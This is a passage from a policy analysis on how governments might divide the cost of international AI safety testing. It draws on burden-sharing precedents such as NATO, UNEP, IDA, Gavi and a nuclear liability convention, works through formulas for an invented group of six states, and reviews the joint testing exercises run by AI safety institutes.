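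NATO's target is also easier to meet than pledges to a pooled fund would be, because nearly all the money that counts towards it pays for a member's own forces, bases and often its own arms industry. The closest AI equivalent would be a target for spending on national institutes. Parliaments would approve that much more readily than a contribution to a joint laboratory, but it would produce the duplicated and secret testing that the group is trying to reduce.

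### A refugee compact without figures

The Global Compact on Refugees, which the UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2018 by 181 votes to two, is non-binding. It calls for predictable and equitable "burden- and responsibility-sharing" but lets each state decide its own contribution. Governments announce pledges at a forum every four years. The 2023 forum produced more than 1,600 pledges, with about $2.2 billion in new financial commitments.

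Most refugees live where they first found safety. At the end of 2024, low- and middle-income countries hosted 73% of them, and the largest hosts were Iran, Turkey, Colombia, Germany and Uganda. A different and smaller set of countries provides the money. The United States provided more than 40% of the refugee agency's income in 2024. When it and several other donors cut back, the agency projected that it would have $3.9 billion in funding for 2025, about a quarter less than the year before and only 37% of the $10.6 billion it needed.

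No donor broke a promise by giving less, because the compact didn't set an amount for each to give. The wording can't fairly be blamed for the whole shortfall, since the same governments were cutting foreign aid generally. But without set amounts, nobody can list the states that are behind on their share, and a minister defending the refugee budget against colleagues has no figure to cite.

Unlike donors, host states such as Uganda can't wait for the next forum, because they face costs as soon as people cross their borders. A state whose hospitals were under attack by a rogue AI agent would likewise have to pay first, because the attack happened there. A fairness principle that set no figures would give it very little to claim from the other states.

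### Negotiated shares at the World Bank

The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. It needs new money every three years. Over several months, officials from donor governments discuss what IDA should do and how much it could lend at different levels of funding. No formula sets each country's share. Negotiators start from what each country gave last time and argue about whose share should rise or fall. Every donor can see what the others are offering.

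In December 2024, donors pledged $23.7 billion to the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, for the three years from July 2025. IDA borrows against its assets to turn this into about $100 billion of financing. The Biden administration pledged $4 billion, or 17% of the donor money, compared with the more than 40% that the United States supplied when IDA began in 1960. IDA survived this long decline in its largest donor's share because other countries grew richer and contributed more of the total. The Trump administration then asked Congress for only $3.2 billion, a fifth less than the pledge, which shows that a new government can cut a pledge even when it was made in front of every other donor.

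After a pledging meeting for the World Bank's International Development Association (IDA), each government signs a formal commitment, sometimes subject to its parliament's approval. The funding round takes effect only once these commitments reach an agreed proportion of the total. Donors choose how much to contribute but are bound by that choice afterwards. This arrangement might suit states that would never accept a binding quota.

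Other donors have also retaliated when the United States fell behind. When Congress stretched a three-year contribution over four years in the early 1980s, several countries slowed their own payments in proportion. That put pressure on Washington, but it further reduced the money going to poor countries. In 1996 donors instead set up a separate one-year fund and barred American companies from bidding for the contracts it paid for, which penalized the United States without reducing the aid.

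### Why some pledges do better

| Scheme | Figure for each state | Review | What a payer gets for itself | Recent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP's fund | From a formula | Published list of payments | Recognition | 77 of 193 states at full share; 85% of the budget raised in 2025 |
| NATO's 2% target | Same percentage for all | Yearly figures and summits | Its own armed forces | 3 members in 2014, all 31 with armed forces expected in 2025 |
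| Refugee compact | None | Forum every four years | Little, for distant donors | Agency expected 37% of its 2025 needs |
| IDA | Negotiated | New round every three years | Votes and influence over lending | $23.7 billion pledged for 2025–28 |

Publishing a figure for each state helps, but UNEP's experience shows that it achieves little alone. UNEP's figures gave small governments an amount they could easily meet but did not influence what large ones paid. IDA's shares influence governments more, although no formula sets them, perhaps because each government has already defended its share to the others. The group of six could combine the two approaches by publishing a formula and then holding a meeting where each finance ministry has to say what it will pay and why.

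Regular review makes a difference mainly when the reviewers can affect something the state wants. NATO's yearly table carried the risk of an argument with the American president, whereas a country that drops off UNEP's list loses an article or a mention on social media. Reserving benefits for contributors, as already suggested for the six, would give their reviews some of the same force.

UNEP's accounts show that donors care a lot about choosing what they pay for. In 2025 it received $288.5 million in earmarked money, more than three times the income of its core fund. Italy gave $39.9 million with some restriction on its use but was not among the top 15 donors to the core fund, the smallest of which gave $1.2 million. Some governments will pay for a named AI laboratory but not for staff to cover the night shift. The six could make it a rule to accept earmarked gifts from a state only after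 it has paid its share of the core budget, but they would have to be prepared to turn money down.

Outside pressure seems to have been the strongest influence on NATO members' defence spending, and it is the one influence that a group of states can't design into a pledge. A severe AI incident might raise AI budgets as the invasion of Ukraine raised defence budgets, but it would be reckless to plan on the extra money.

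We can't tell how much each feature contributes because there are only four schemes and they differ in so many ways. Laboratory experiments allow cleaner comparisons, but they study people rather than governments.

### Experiments with pledge and review

Under the Paris climate agreement, each country announces its own target and the others examine it, a process known as pledge and review. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg turned this process into a game for groups of students. The players chose a common target, made individual pledges and then contributed real money. In some versions, they also graded either one another's pledges before anyone contributed or one another's contributions afterwards.

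The review led players to choose higher targets and pledge more, but it had much less effect on what they paid. In Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment, which had no grading, players who didn't know the threshold gave far less than they promised. The second experiment suggests that peer criticism can widen such a gap as easily as close it, since players win approval as soon as they promise more but pay nothing until later.

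A separate climate experiment, *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2024), tested pledges, financial penalties and peer evaluation, separately and in combination. The voluntary agreements did not reduce emissions.

Review probably influences governments more than it influences students, and NATO's members did respond to being reviewed. But the results are a good reason to review payments rather than pledges, and not to celebrate at the pledging conference.

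### Making a pledge worth something

Several mechanisms go further than criticism by changing what a state gains or loses when it withholds money. In the hypothetical group of six states used earlier, A already pays $30 million a year for testing, and all six are considering another $30 million, split by GDP. Under the earlier assumptions, the extra testing is worth $45 million to the group. B would pay $6 million of the cost and receive $9 million of the benefit.

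If the other five pay regardless of what B does, B does better to keep its $6 million, because the group still buys most of the tests and B loses only about $1.3 million in benefit. But if the six make conditional pledges, which fall due only if they reach the full $30 million in total, B's refusal would stop the whole programme and lose it $9 million in benefit, so it does better to pay.

A minimum of exactly $30 million is too strict, however, because F could then stop the programme by withholding $600,000. With a minimum of $28 million, the programme could survive without either E or F, but not if any one of the four larger states withheld its contribution. The lower minimum puts less pressure on the two smallest contributors, who have little money anyway, but it prevents them from holding up the rest.

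The group may also be tempted to drop the minimum. If B refuses to pay, the other five would still gain by going ahead with their $24 million, and B knows this. The minimum will therefore work only if the group can't quietly abandon it. The states could, for example, pay into a holding account by a fixed date and instruct the bank to return the money automatically if the total is too low. This also prevents a state from triggering everyone else's payments with a promise it doesn't keep.

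Matching works by making each contribution buy more testing. After $36 million of spending, another dollar of testing is worth $1.80 to the group but only $0.36 to B. If A added $1.80 to every dollar from B, each of B's dollars would fund $2.80 of testing. That testing would be worth $1.01 to B, so B would just about agree, and A would gain $2.52 for its $1.80. F is too small for this to work, because A would have to add nearly $27 to each dollar from F.

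From 2003, American law limited US contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to a third of the total, a form of matching. Every American dollar needed two from other donors, which gave them a reason to contribute and assured Congress that the US wasn't paying alone. The risk of such a rule is that when other donors cut their contributions, the ceiling on American money also falls, by $1 million for every $2 million they cut.

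Multi-year pledges address the yearly uncertainty that keeps a laboratory from hiring permanent staff. The vaccine alliance Gavi has taken this approach furthest. Its donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi can then spend the investors' money at once while the donors gradually repay it. According to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), these bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

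The six could use this method to build a secure testing facility, which costs a lot up front and then lasts for years. It would be a poor way to pay salaries, because the interest adds to the cost and the money for later years would already be spent. The method also requires a legal commitment, though each government would choose its own amount, as at IDA.

Finally, the group should publish accounts that list each state's indicative share, pledge and cash paid side by side. Given UNEP's figures, it could also publish the percentage of the total budget received, so that readers can see a fall in income even when the number of tiny contributions is rising.

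### What the UN has raised for AI

The United Nations has little money of its own for AI and relies on the same kind of voluntary giving. It created its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without allocating any new money from the regular budget. The Dialogue therefore depends on voluntary contributions and on support from existing UN organisations, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). The resolution that created the Dialogue also set up the scientific panel on AI, which appears to be funded in much the same way. Norway, UNEP's largest core donor in 2025 and one of the two countries behind the Call for Control, paid for Camelli and de Mooij's paper.

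A few friendly governments can easily cover the cost of two days of meetings a year. A permanent programme for testing frontier models would be harder to fund. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a common framework for evaluating these models, and somebody would have to pay the people who apply it.

Secretary-General António Guterres made a much more expensive proposal in July 2025, in the report that describes Gavi's bonds. A Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1–3 billion, would aim to give the least equipped countries a minimum of computing power, data, skills and usable models within two to four years. Safety testing is not its main purpose, but according to the report, the same basic capacity should also help these countries take part in setting standards. Governments and charities would supply the core money "based on their capacity to contribute". The proposal gives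 no figure for any state, so in this respect it resembles the refugee compact more than UNEP's scale.

An African AI summit in early 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion fund, and the EU launched €200 billion of investment in AI and related projects. According to the report, many such announcements remain preliminary, and several had no clearly identified source of funding. Negotiators should therefore not count the announced money as available for testing or incident response until somebody has named a payer.

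One of the more unusual proposals is for large technology platforms to voluntarily donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in such transactions. The report compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments imposed that charge on passengers, while a platform could stop donating if its shareholders complained. Other options include loans from development banks alongside the fund's own grants, and cancelling a poor country's debt if it invests the savings in AI capacity.

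The report's governance recommendations are to publish contributions and decisions and to pay some grants only when a country reaches agreed milestones. These rules would make donors more confident about how the money is used, but would do nothing to make a reluctant donor pay.

UNEP's experience suggests how large that difficulty could be. If the AI fund asked for $1 billion using the UN scale, the United States and China's shares would total about $420 million. If both responded as they did to UNEP in 2025, they would pay only $14 million of that. Norway and other generous European countries covered most of a $40 million gap at UNEP, but they could hardly cover one ten times as large. For a fund of that size, a conditional pledge from one of the two biggest economies would be worth more than full payment by a hundred of the smallest.

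## Calculating an indicative share for each state

UNEP takes its suggested shares from the UN scale, which measures capacity to pay. If the six invented states used GDP in the same way, A's suggested share would be $50 million of their $100 million budget. B to F might think that too low if companies in A do 80% of the group's frontier development, because most of the models that need testing would come from A. A's negotiators could reply that people in all six countries use those models. Both principles are fair, and each would lower the bill of the side that proposes it. The group has to decide how much weight to give each principle before it can calculate shares.

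### Four grounds for a share

| Ground | Who pays less | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | Poorer states | GDP, national income, UN rates |
| Benefit received | States that use little AI | Number of users, spending on AI services |
| Contribution to the risk | States without frontier developers | Hosted computing power, developer revenue |
| Capacity to help | States without evaluators or secure sites | Qualified staff, secure computers |

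Ability to pay is the easiest ground to defend, because a million dollars costs a poor country more clinics than a rich one. It is also the easiest to measure, and a small group can reuse the UN's work. The International Seabed Authority (2026), which regulates mining on the ocean floor, takes the UN rates and adjusts them for its own membership, with a ceiling of 22% and a floor of 0.01%. Without the ceiling and floor, the adjustment is a single division:

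state's share = state's UN rate ÷ sum of all members' UN rates

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization uses nearly the same rates as the UN. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) gives 6.931% for Japan, 5.693% for Germany, 3.992% for the United Kingdom and 3.859% for France. These rates add up to 20.475%, so in a group of only these four states, Japan's share would be 33.9%, Germany's 27.8%, the United Kingdom's 19.5% and France's 18.8%. The weakness of this basis is that a rich country with hardly any AI industry may get a larger bill than a poorer one that hosts a frontier developer.

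If states pay according to how much they benefit, those with more to lose pay more, as with insurance premiums. This suits a voluntary scheme because each state has a self-interested reason to pay for something it uses. But a poor country that has adopted AI in its hospitals and tax office would pay more than an equally poor one that has not, at a time when it can least afford another expense.

The argument from risk is that whoever creates a danger should pay to control it. It extends to governments that host frontier developers, because they tax those developers and have the legal power to restrain them. The IOPC Funds (2025), which compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, apply this reasoning to companies and charge those that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil in a year. One of the funds also treats every member state as receiving at least a million tonnes, so a state with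 little oil trade still contributes. If states shared AI costs according to risk, the largest bill would go to the state whose refusal would most damage the arrangement. A's ministers might well reject a formula that treats their most successful industry like a polluter.

A state's capacity to help differs from its wealth, since a rich state may have no evaluators. It makes sense to give a state with more capacity more of the work, but not to charge it more. If C had spent ten years building an excellent institute and the formula then raised its share, other governments would be less willing to build one. The six states should therefore leave capacity out of the calculation and use it to decide which states may contribute partly in staff or equipment.

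### How a nuclear treaty combines two grounds

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1997, bases states' shares on both their contribution to the risk and their ability to pay. After an accident, the state with the reactor normally provides at least 300 million SDRs (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, each worth somewhat more than a dollar). If that is not enough, all the parties pay into a common fund. Article IV, printed in the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998), sets out the calculation.

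1. Multiply the thermal power of a state's reactors, in megawatts, by 300 SDRs.
2. Add up these amounts for all the parties and take 10% of the total.
3. Divide that 10% among all the parties in proportion to their UN rates, whether or not they have reactors.
4. Add each state's two amounts together. A state on the minimum UN rate with no reactors pays nothing.
5. Apply a cap. Unless the accident happened on its territory, no state pays a larger percentage of the total than its UN rate plus eight percentage points.

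In one line, before the cap:

contribution = 300 × state's megawatts + state's share of UN rates × 10% × (300 × all parties' megawatts)

Suppose the parties have 400,000 megawatts between them, the minimum the convention needed to enter into force. Step 1 gives 120 million SDRs and step 2 adds 12 million. A state with a tenth of the reactor capacity and a fifth of the combined UN rates would pay 12 million plus 2.4 million, or 14.4 million SDRs. A state with the same UN rate but no reactors would pay only 2.4 million.

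The IAEA's web page *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)*, which accompanies an online calculator, describes the split as 90% by reactor capacity and 10% by UN assessment rate. The actual split is about 91% to 9%, because the treaty adds the 10% on top of the capacity-based total.

The cap temporarily protected states that joined early, because with few members, a state with many reactors could have faced most of the bill. The cap rises by one percentage point once the parties' total capacity reaches 625,000 megawatts, and by another point for every additional 75,000 megawatts. Under Article IV, the other parties don't pay a capped state's excess, as they do under the UN's scale, so the fund gets smaller.

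The formula is deliberately crude, which leaves governments little to argue about. A badly run reactor counts the same as a well-run one of equal power, and fuel plants don't count. Thermal power means the maximum that a national regulator has authorised. A reactor counts from the day its operator first loads fuel until all the fuel is permanently in safe storage. Each state declares its own reactors, and any other party can object within three months. If the objection succeeds, the correction applies from the date of the objection.

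### Ships and trade

The IMO and the WTO both charge members mainly by activity, but a country's share can be very different at each. Liberia's 2025 contribution to the IMO was £5.5 million out of £37.5 million, or nearly 15%, according to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*. At the WTO, where contributions follow a member's share of international trade, Liberia paid the minimum of 0.015% that year, or 30,465 Swiss francs. The WTO's *Annual Report* puts the US share at 11.370%, about half its share at the UN.

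Liberia's IMO bill is so large because shipowners from all over the world register their vessels there, and the IMO counts a ship's tonnage toward the state whose flag it flies. IMO's *Resolution A.726(17)* (1991) divided 2.94% of the budget equally among members, roughly another tenth according to their UN rates, and more than four fifths according to tonnage. Liberia earns fees from the ships, which makes the charge less unfair than it looks, but many of the people who own the ships and profit most from them live elsewhere.

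That resolution also shows why a formula should avoid wide bands. For the part of the charge based on UN rates, it assigned 275 units to a state responsible for between 7.01% and 10% of the UN budget, and 625 units to a state responsible for more than 10%. Slight economic growth could therefore more than double that part of a state's bill.

Shares based on trade can be out of proportion to the size of a state's economy. Singapore pays 2.621% of the WTO budget and Spain 1.869%, although Spain's economy is much larger. Singapore's share is higher partly because its trade figures include goods that pass through its port on their way to other countries. A state that mostly relays AI services between other countries would likewise have a large share for the size of its economy.

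Neither example proves that a fair formula gets states to pay. The IMO collected 99.10% of its 2025 contributions, according to IMO's *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements*, but it also returns part of its interest earnings to members that pay promptly. The logic of the WTO's formula is equally clear, yet the United States was at least a year behind on its payments in early 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*. The US disagreement with the WTO was about trade rules and judges, which a better formula would not have settled.

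### What to count for AI

An AI formula needs a measure as easy to check as a reactor's licensed power. No measure quite fits, but the computing power each state hosts comes closest, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and governments know where they are. However, the same chips can train a frontier model one month and recommend films the next. Chips also age quickly, so the group would have to convert different generations into a common unit.

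The ownership problem resembles Liberia's. In the invented group, a developer based in A might move some of its work to a data centre in E. If the formula counts computing power where it is hosted, A's development share might fall from 80% to 65% and E's rise from zero to 15%. With a weight of 30% on development, E's bill would rise by $4.5 million a year, nearly doubling the $5 million calculated for it below, although the engineers and profits stay in A. Counting computing power by the developer's headquarters avoids this, but then E pays nothing for a risky activity on its territory that only its police can shut down. The six states could split each data centre's capacity equally between the host and the headquarters state, which would be arbitrary but easy for every state to calculate.

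Developer revenue seems simpler because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but a multinational can book its sales in whichever country taxes them least. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A company that gives away the weights of a powerful model may earn nothing from it, even though anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, while a profitable translation service might need hardly any testing.

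Use is the hardest of the three to measure. Companies could count paying customers by country, but a firm in B may buy access to a model and build it into an app whose users are in F. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no record of that use. Even a perfect count of users would give equal weight to a student who asks an occasional question and a bank that runs an autonomous agent on its network all night.

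The group can limit the damage from a bad indicator by giving it a small weight, because

error in a state's share = weight of the indicator × error in the indicator

If the development figures put B at 10% when the true number is 20%, a weight of 30% on those figures makes B's share three points too low, and the other states pay an extra $3 million a year. With a weight of 10%, they pay an extra $1 million.

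States will be tempted to report low numbers whatever the weight. The nuclear convention uses open declarations and a period for objections, which would work for data centres but less well for confidential sales. The IHO, an organisation of states that produce sea charts, gives governments a reason not to understate their tonnage, because the same figures set their contributions for 2027 to 2029 and their number of votes in the 2029 election of its leaders. Curl prefers to separate votes from contributions so that poorer countries keep their influence. CERN does this by giving each member one vote. Curl's approach is safer for the six states, because allocating votes by development share would put A in charge of deciding how thoroughly to test its own models.

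The figures also need regular updates, but sudden changes cause problems. China's rate at the FAO rose by almost a third in one year, from 15.256% in FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025) to 20.006%, while Japan's fell from 8.034% to 6.931%. AI indicators could change even faster, since one successful company could greatly increase a small state's development share. The six could average each indicator over three years and let no state's share rise by more than a tenth in a year, a limit that would spread an increase like China's over three years.

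### Working out the six shares

All the percentages here are invented. The group measures ability to pay by GDP, contribution to the risk by frontier development, and benefit by use of AI.

| State | GDP | Development | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| E | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| F | 2% | 0% | 5% |

Suppose the six agree on weights of 50% for GDP, 30% for development and 20% for use. Then

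share = 0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × development + 0.2 × use

For A, this is 25 + 24 + 8 = 57. Since the budget is $100 million, each percentage point is worth $1 million.

| State | From GDP | From development | From use | Indicative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 24 | 8 | 57 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| C | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| D | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

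The weights are a political choice, and statistics cannot establish whether development should count for 30% or 40%. The group can calculate the shares under several sets of weights before it negotiates, so that every finance ministry knows how much its state would contribute under each. The weights below are in the order GDP, development, use.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
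| 100, 0, 0 | 50 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 57 | 17 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 2 |
| One third each | 56.7 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 30, 50, 20 | 63 | 15 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 30, 20, 50 | 51 | 18 | 12.1 | 9 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| 9, 91, 0 (nuclear formula, no cap) | 77.3 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Moving ten points of weight from GDP to development adds $3 million to A's bill. Moving ten points from GDP to use cuts A's bill by $1 million and doesn't change what B or D pays, because each has the same share of use as of GDP. C, E and F would oppose that change. F faces the largest relative increase, since its share nearly doubles between the fourth row and the fifth.

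The second and third rows are almost identical, so a group that can't agree on weights might choose equal ones, at least if its indicators are similar to these. It should avoid the nuclear split because A would pay more than three quarters of the bill, and E and F would pay so little that they would have hardly any stake in how well the group spent the money.

### Capping the largest share

A's government may insist on a ceiling, and the others might also want one so that they don't depend too heavily on A. With A at 57%, the other five contribute $43 million, which is less than the $55 million core. Suppose the group caps A at 35%. Somebody has to pay the remaining 22 points, and the simplest method is to spread them in proportion to the other states' existing shares. Those add up to 43 and now have to reach 65, so

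new share = old share × 65 ÷ 43

F's share rises from 2% to 3.0%. F would then pay more than twice as much per dollar of GDP as A, which is hard to justify on any of the four grounds. The group can correct this by holding F at 2%. The shares of B to E add up to 41% and must then reach 63%, so the group multiplies each by 63 ÷ 41.

| State | No cap | A capped at 35, excess spread pro rata | A capped at 35, F held at 2 |
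|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 17 | 25.7 | 26.1 |
| C | 10.5 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| D | 8.5 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| E | 5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| F | 2 | 3.0 | 2 |

Protecting F adds only about $0.4 million to B's bill and about $0.1 million to E's. The cap costs much more, raising B's bill by more than half.

The cap also removes most of the effect of the choice of weights. If the group had used GDP alone and then capped A at 35%, the other five shares would have been 26%, 15.6%, 13%, 7.8% and 2.6%, and no state's bill would have differed from the pro rata column by much more than $0.4 million. Negotiators might spend months establishing that A should pay for its developers, then undo the result by agreeing to a cap. They should discuss the weights and the cap together.

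A 35% cap is probably too low for a voluntary scheme. In the earlier free-riding example, A would buy $30 million of testing a year even if nobody else paid, but the cap limits its share of the $60 million testing budget to $21 million. The other five states would pay the remaining $39 million, yet the full budget is worth only $22.5 million more to them than the testing A would buy alone, so they would do better to pay nothing and rely on A. Even without the cap, they would pay $25.8 million and still be slightly worse off than if they relied on A.

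As before, one remedy is to split only the $30 million of testing that A would not buy alone, this time by the uncapped shares. Every state then gains compared with waiting, although A pays $47.1 million of the $60 million. The group could also set a higher cap. The nuclear convention caps a state's share at eight percentage points above its UN rate. With GDP share in place of the UN rate, A's cap would be 58%, just above its calculated share. Or the group could treat the excess as the convention does and let the budget shrink. If A paid $35 million and the others paid their original shares, the group would have $78 million, enough for the core and about half of the rest.

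### Giving credit for staff, computers and access

Some of the six states will want to pay partly in kind. If the AI group accepted these contributions without counting them, it would discourage the ones that are hardest to buy, such as experienced evaluators who wouldn't leave their national institute for any salary. Not counting them is the easiest rule, and it works for the World Maritime University in Malmö, which the IMO controls. The university doesn't recognise in-kind services in its accounts, but it has a loyal host in the city, which provides its building rent-free.

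If the six do give credit, they need to agree on a common price list before anyone makes an offer. IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for an expert, including benefits and running costs, is about $29,000 a month. The group could use that price for every evaluator of similar experience, whichever state sends them. A state with low salaries would get more credit than it spends, and one with high salaries would get less, but the group would not need to inspect payrolls. For computing power, the price should be the lowest that the provider charges any large customer. The joint laboratory should also publish a list of what it needs each year and give credit only for items on it. Otherwise, states may send it ageing chips it doesn't need.

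Capping the fraction of each share that a state can pay in kind keeps enough cash in the budget. If all six states met their shares under a 40% cap, the group would receive at least $60 million in cash, slightly more than its $55 million core. Under a 50% cap, cash could fall to $50 million, and the group might be unable to pay the duty team while holding more computing credits than it could use.

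States should get no credit for work they would have done anyway. This is the hardest rule to apply, since no one can observe what a government would have done. The group could record how much testing each state shared with the others in the year before the scheme began and count only what goes beyond that. A state that was already sharing a lot would have some reason to complain, because a state starting from zero would get credit for everything it shared. To address this, the six might also give a state credit for handing over old results it had kept secret, equal to what it spends preparing them for release.

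State C's uncapped share is $10.5 million. It offers 20 evaluators for a year, worth $7 million on the price list. Five of them already do tests that C shares with the group, so only 15 count, which reduces the credit to $5.25 million. The 40% limit reduces it again, to $4.2 million. C therefore pays the remaining $6.3 million in cash.

Inflated prices can defeat the whole arrangement. Suppose there is no price list, and A meets $40 million of its $57 million share with computing credits at the supplier's published price, when the group could have bought the same service for $16 million. A's real contribution is $33 million. The accounts show a full budget of $100 million, but the laboratory is $24 million short. If every state does the same, the real value of the budget is

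real value = published total × (1 − f × (1 − 1 ÷ k))

where *f* is the fraction paid in kind and *k* is the number of times by which states overvalue it. With 70% in kind at two and a half times the fair price, a published $100 million is worth $58 million. With the limit of 40%, it is worth $76 million, so the limit contains the damage but doesn't prevent it.

The effect on trust may be worse than the lost money. Indicative shares put pressure on governments only if people can compare what each one gives. Once B's officials learn how A valued its credits, they have a reason to overvalue their own, and nobody can tell from the accounts who is free-riding. Overvalued gifts could also trigger conditional pledges by raising the total to the agreed minimum on paper. The other states would then owe cash to a programme that could not afford to run. An outside auditor should therefore value large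 gifts before they count towards any minimum.

### Whether a share turns into a quota or a ceiling

A cautious treasury lawyer may object to publishing any figure for a state's share. The payment is voluntary today, but in five years other governments may call it the state's customary payment, and in ten a treaty may make it binding. The governments that founded UNEP's fund also avoided a formula that might have become compulsory.

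UNEP's experience suggests that a voluntary share rarely becomes a binding quota by itself. Its indicative scale is still voluntary after more than two decades, and the states that paid nothing in 2025 broke no legal duty. Repeated payment doesn't create an obligation under customary international law unless states pay because they believe the law requires it. Turning a share into a quota would normally take a new agreement, which state A could refuse to sign.

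The group can also use its wording to make clearer that the shares are not binding. Under the nuclear convention, parties "shall make available" public funds, which creates a duty. The six could instead write that each state "is invited to consider" its share, let the scale expire after three years unless they renew it, and state that payment sets no precedent. They could also have an independent statistician publish the figures, so that no government has to vote for them. This would avoid a veto, but ministers would not have defended the figures in front of one another, as IDA's donors do.

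The lawyer's fear is more justified politically than legally. Opposition parties and journalists will quote the number, and a minister who pays half of it will have to explain why. That pressure is the reason to publish the number. A government that doesn't want it doesn't really want an indicative share, and the others should find that out before they budget for its contribution.

The opposite worry is that a generous state will pay only its indicative share. NATO's record partly supports this, since many members' defence spending stopped just above the 2% target. At UNEP, however, Germany and Norway gave far more than the UN scale would require. A published figure seems to limit what reluctant governments pay, and to matter less to those with their own reasons to give.

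A state is most likely to treat its share as the most it will pay when that share is capped. If the published figure for A is $35 million, its finance minister can pay that amount and truthfully announce that A has paid in full, even though the same formula gave $57 million before the cap. The group should publish both numbers, describe every share as a minimum, and list any extra payments separately. Unlike UNEP, it should never use a state's past generosity as a reason to ask that state for more.

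## Dividing the cost of safety testing between states and developers

Each of the six invented states now has an indicative share, and C wants to cover part of its share by providing evaluators. The states still have to decide which institutes will do the $60 million of testing and whether the companies that build the models should pay for some of it. Real institutes have tested models together three times since 2024, and their experience can offer some guidance on dividing the work.

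### The network and its joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. In its mission statement, the Network (2024) said that members might test models jointly and share results from their national tests "as appropriate", which does not commit any member to sharing a particular result.

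In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). China and India are not members.

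In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to work out who ran the models in the joint exercises. This is the best guide to who supplied the computing power.

| Exercise | Leaders, all of whom ran models | Others who ran models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: basic methods | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | None recorded |
| February 2025: languages and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Australia |
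| July 2025: AI agents | Singapore, United Kingdom | Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea |

In the first exercise, the three leaders each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same primary-school maths problems. The model solved about 95% of them in the British team's test and about 96% in the American team's, but 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, mainly because the American team had put more work into its instructions to the model.

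For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore used them to test two models in ten languages, while Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language to see whether a different computer set-up changed the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though both models stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English results. Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

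The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that even on the groups of tasks they handled best, the agents behaved safely only about 60–70% of the time, compared with about 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. The models and tasks differed, so the drop is only rough evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

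In the cybersecurity tests from that exercise, letting an agent process five million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt instead of 2.5 million brought almost no extra successes. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts per task, although the institutes had run ten. More capable models may well need the larger token allowance, but a group that checks this on a few tasks first could avoid paying for a lot of unnecessary computing.

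All three exercises were meant to improve testing methods. None included a joint test of an unreleased frontier model. The invented group wants to buy such a test, which would require much more trust from the developer. Smaller groups can also follow up on questions raised by a joint exercise. After the third exercise, the Singaporean and Korean institutes ran their own study of how agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

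The network doesn't appear to have a common budget. It launched without a secretariat or dedicated funding, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the think tank IAPS (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch, the network announced more than $11 million, but only for research on AI-generated content. Neither the announcement of Britain's role as coordinator nor the account of the Seoul meeting mentions a shared fund. Each institute presumably still pays for its own part, and Britain for the coordination.

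### Three ways to divide the tests

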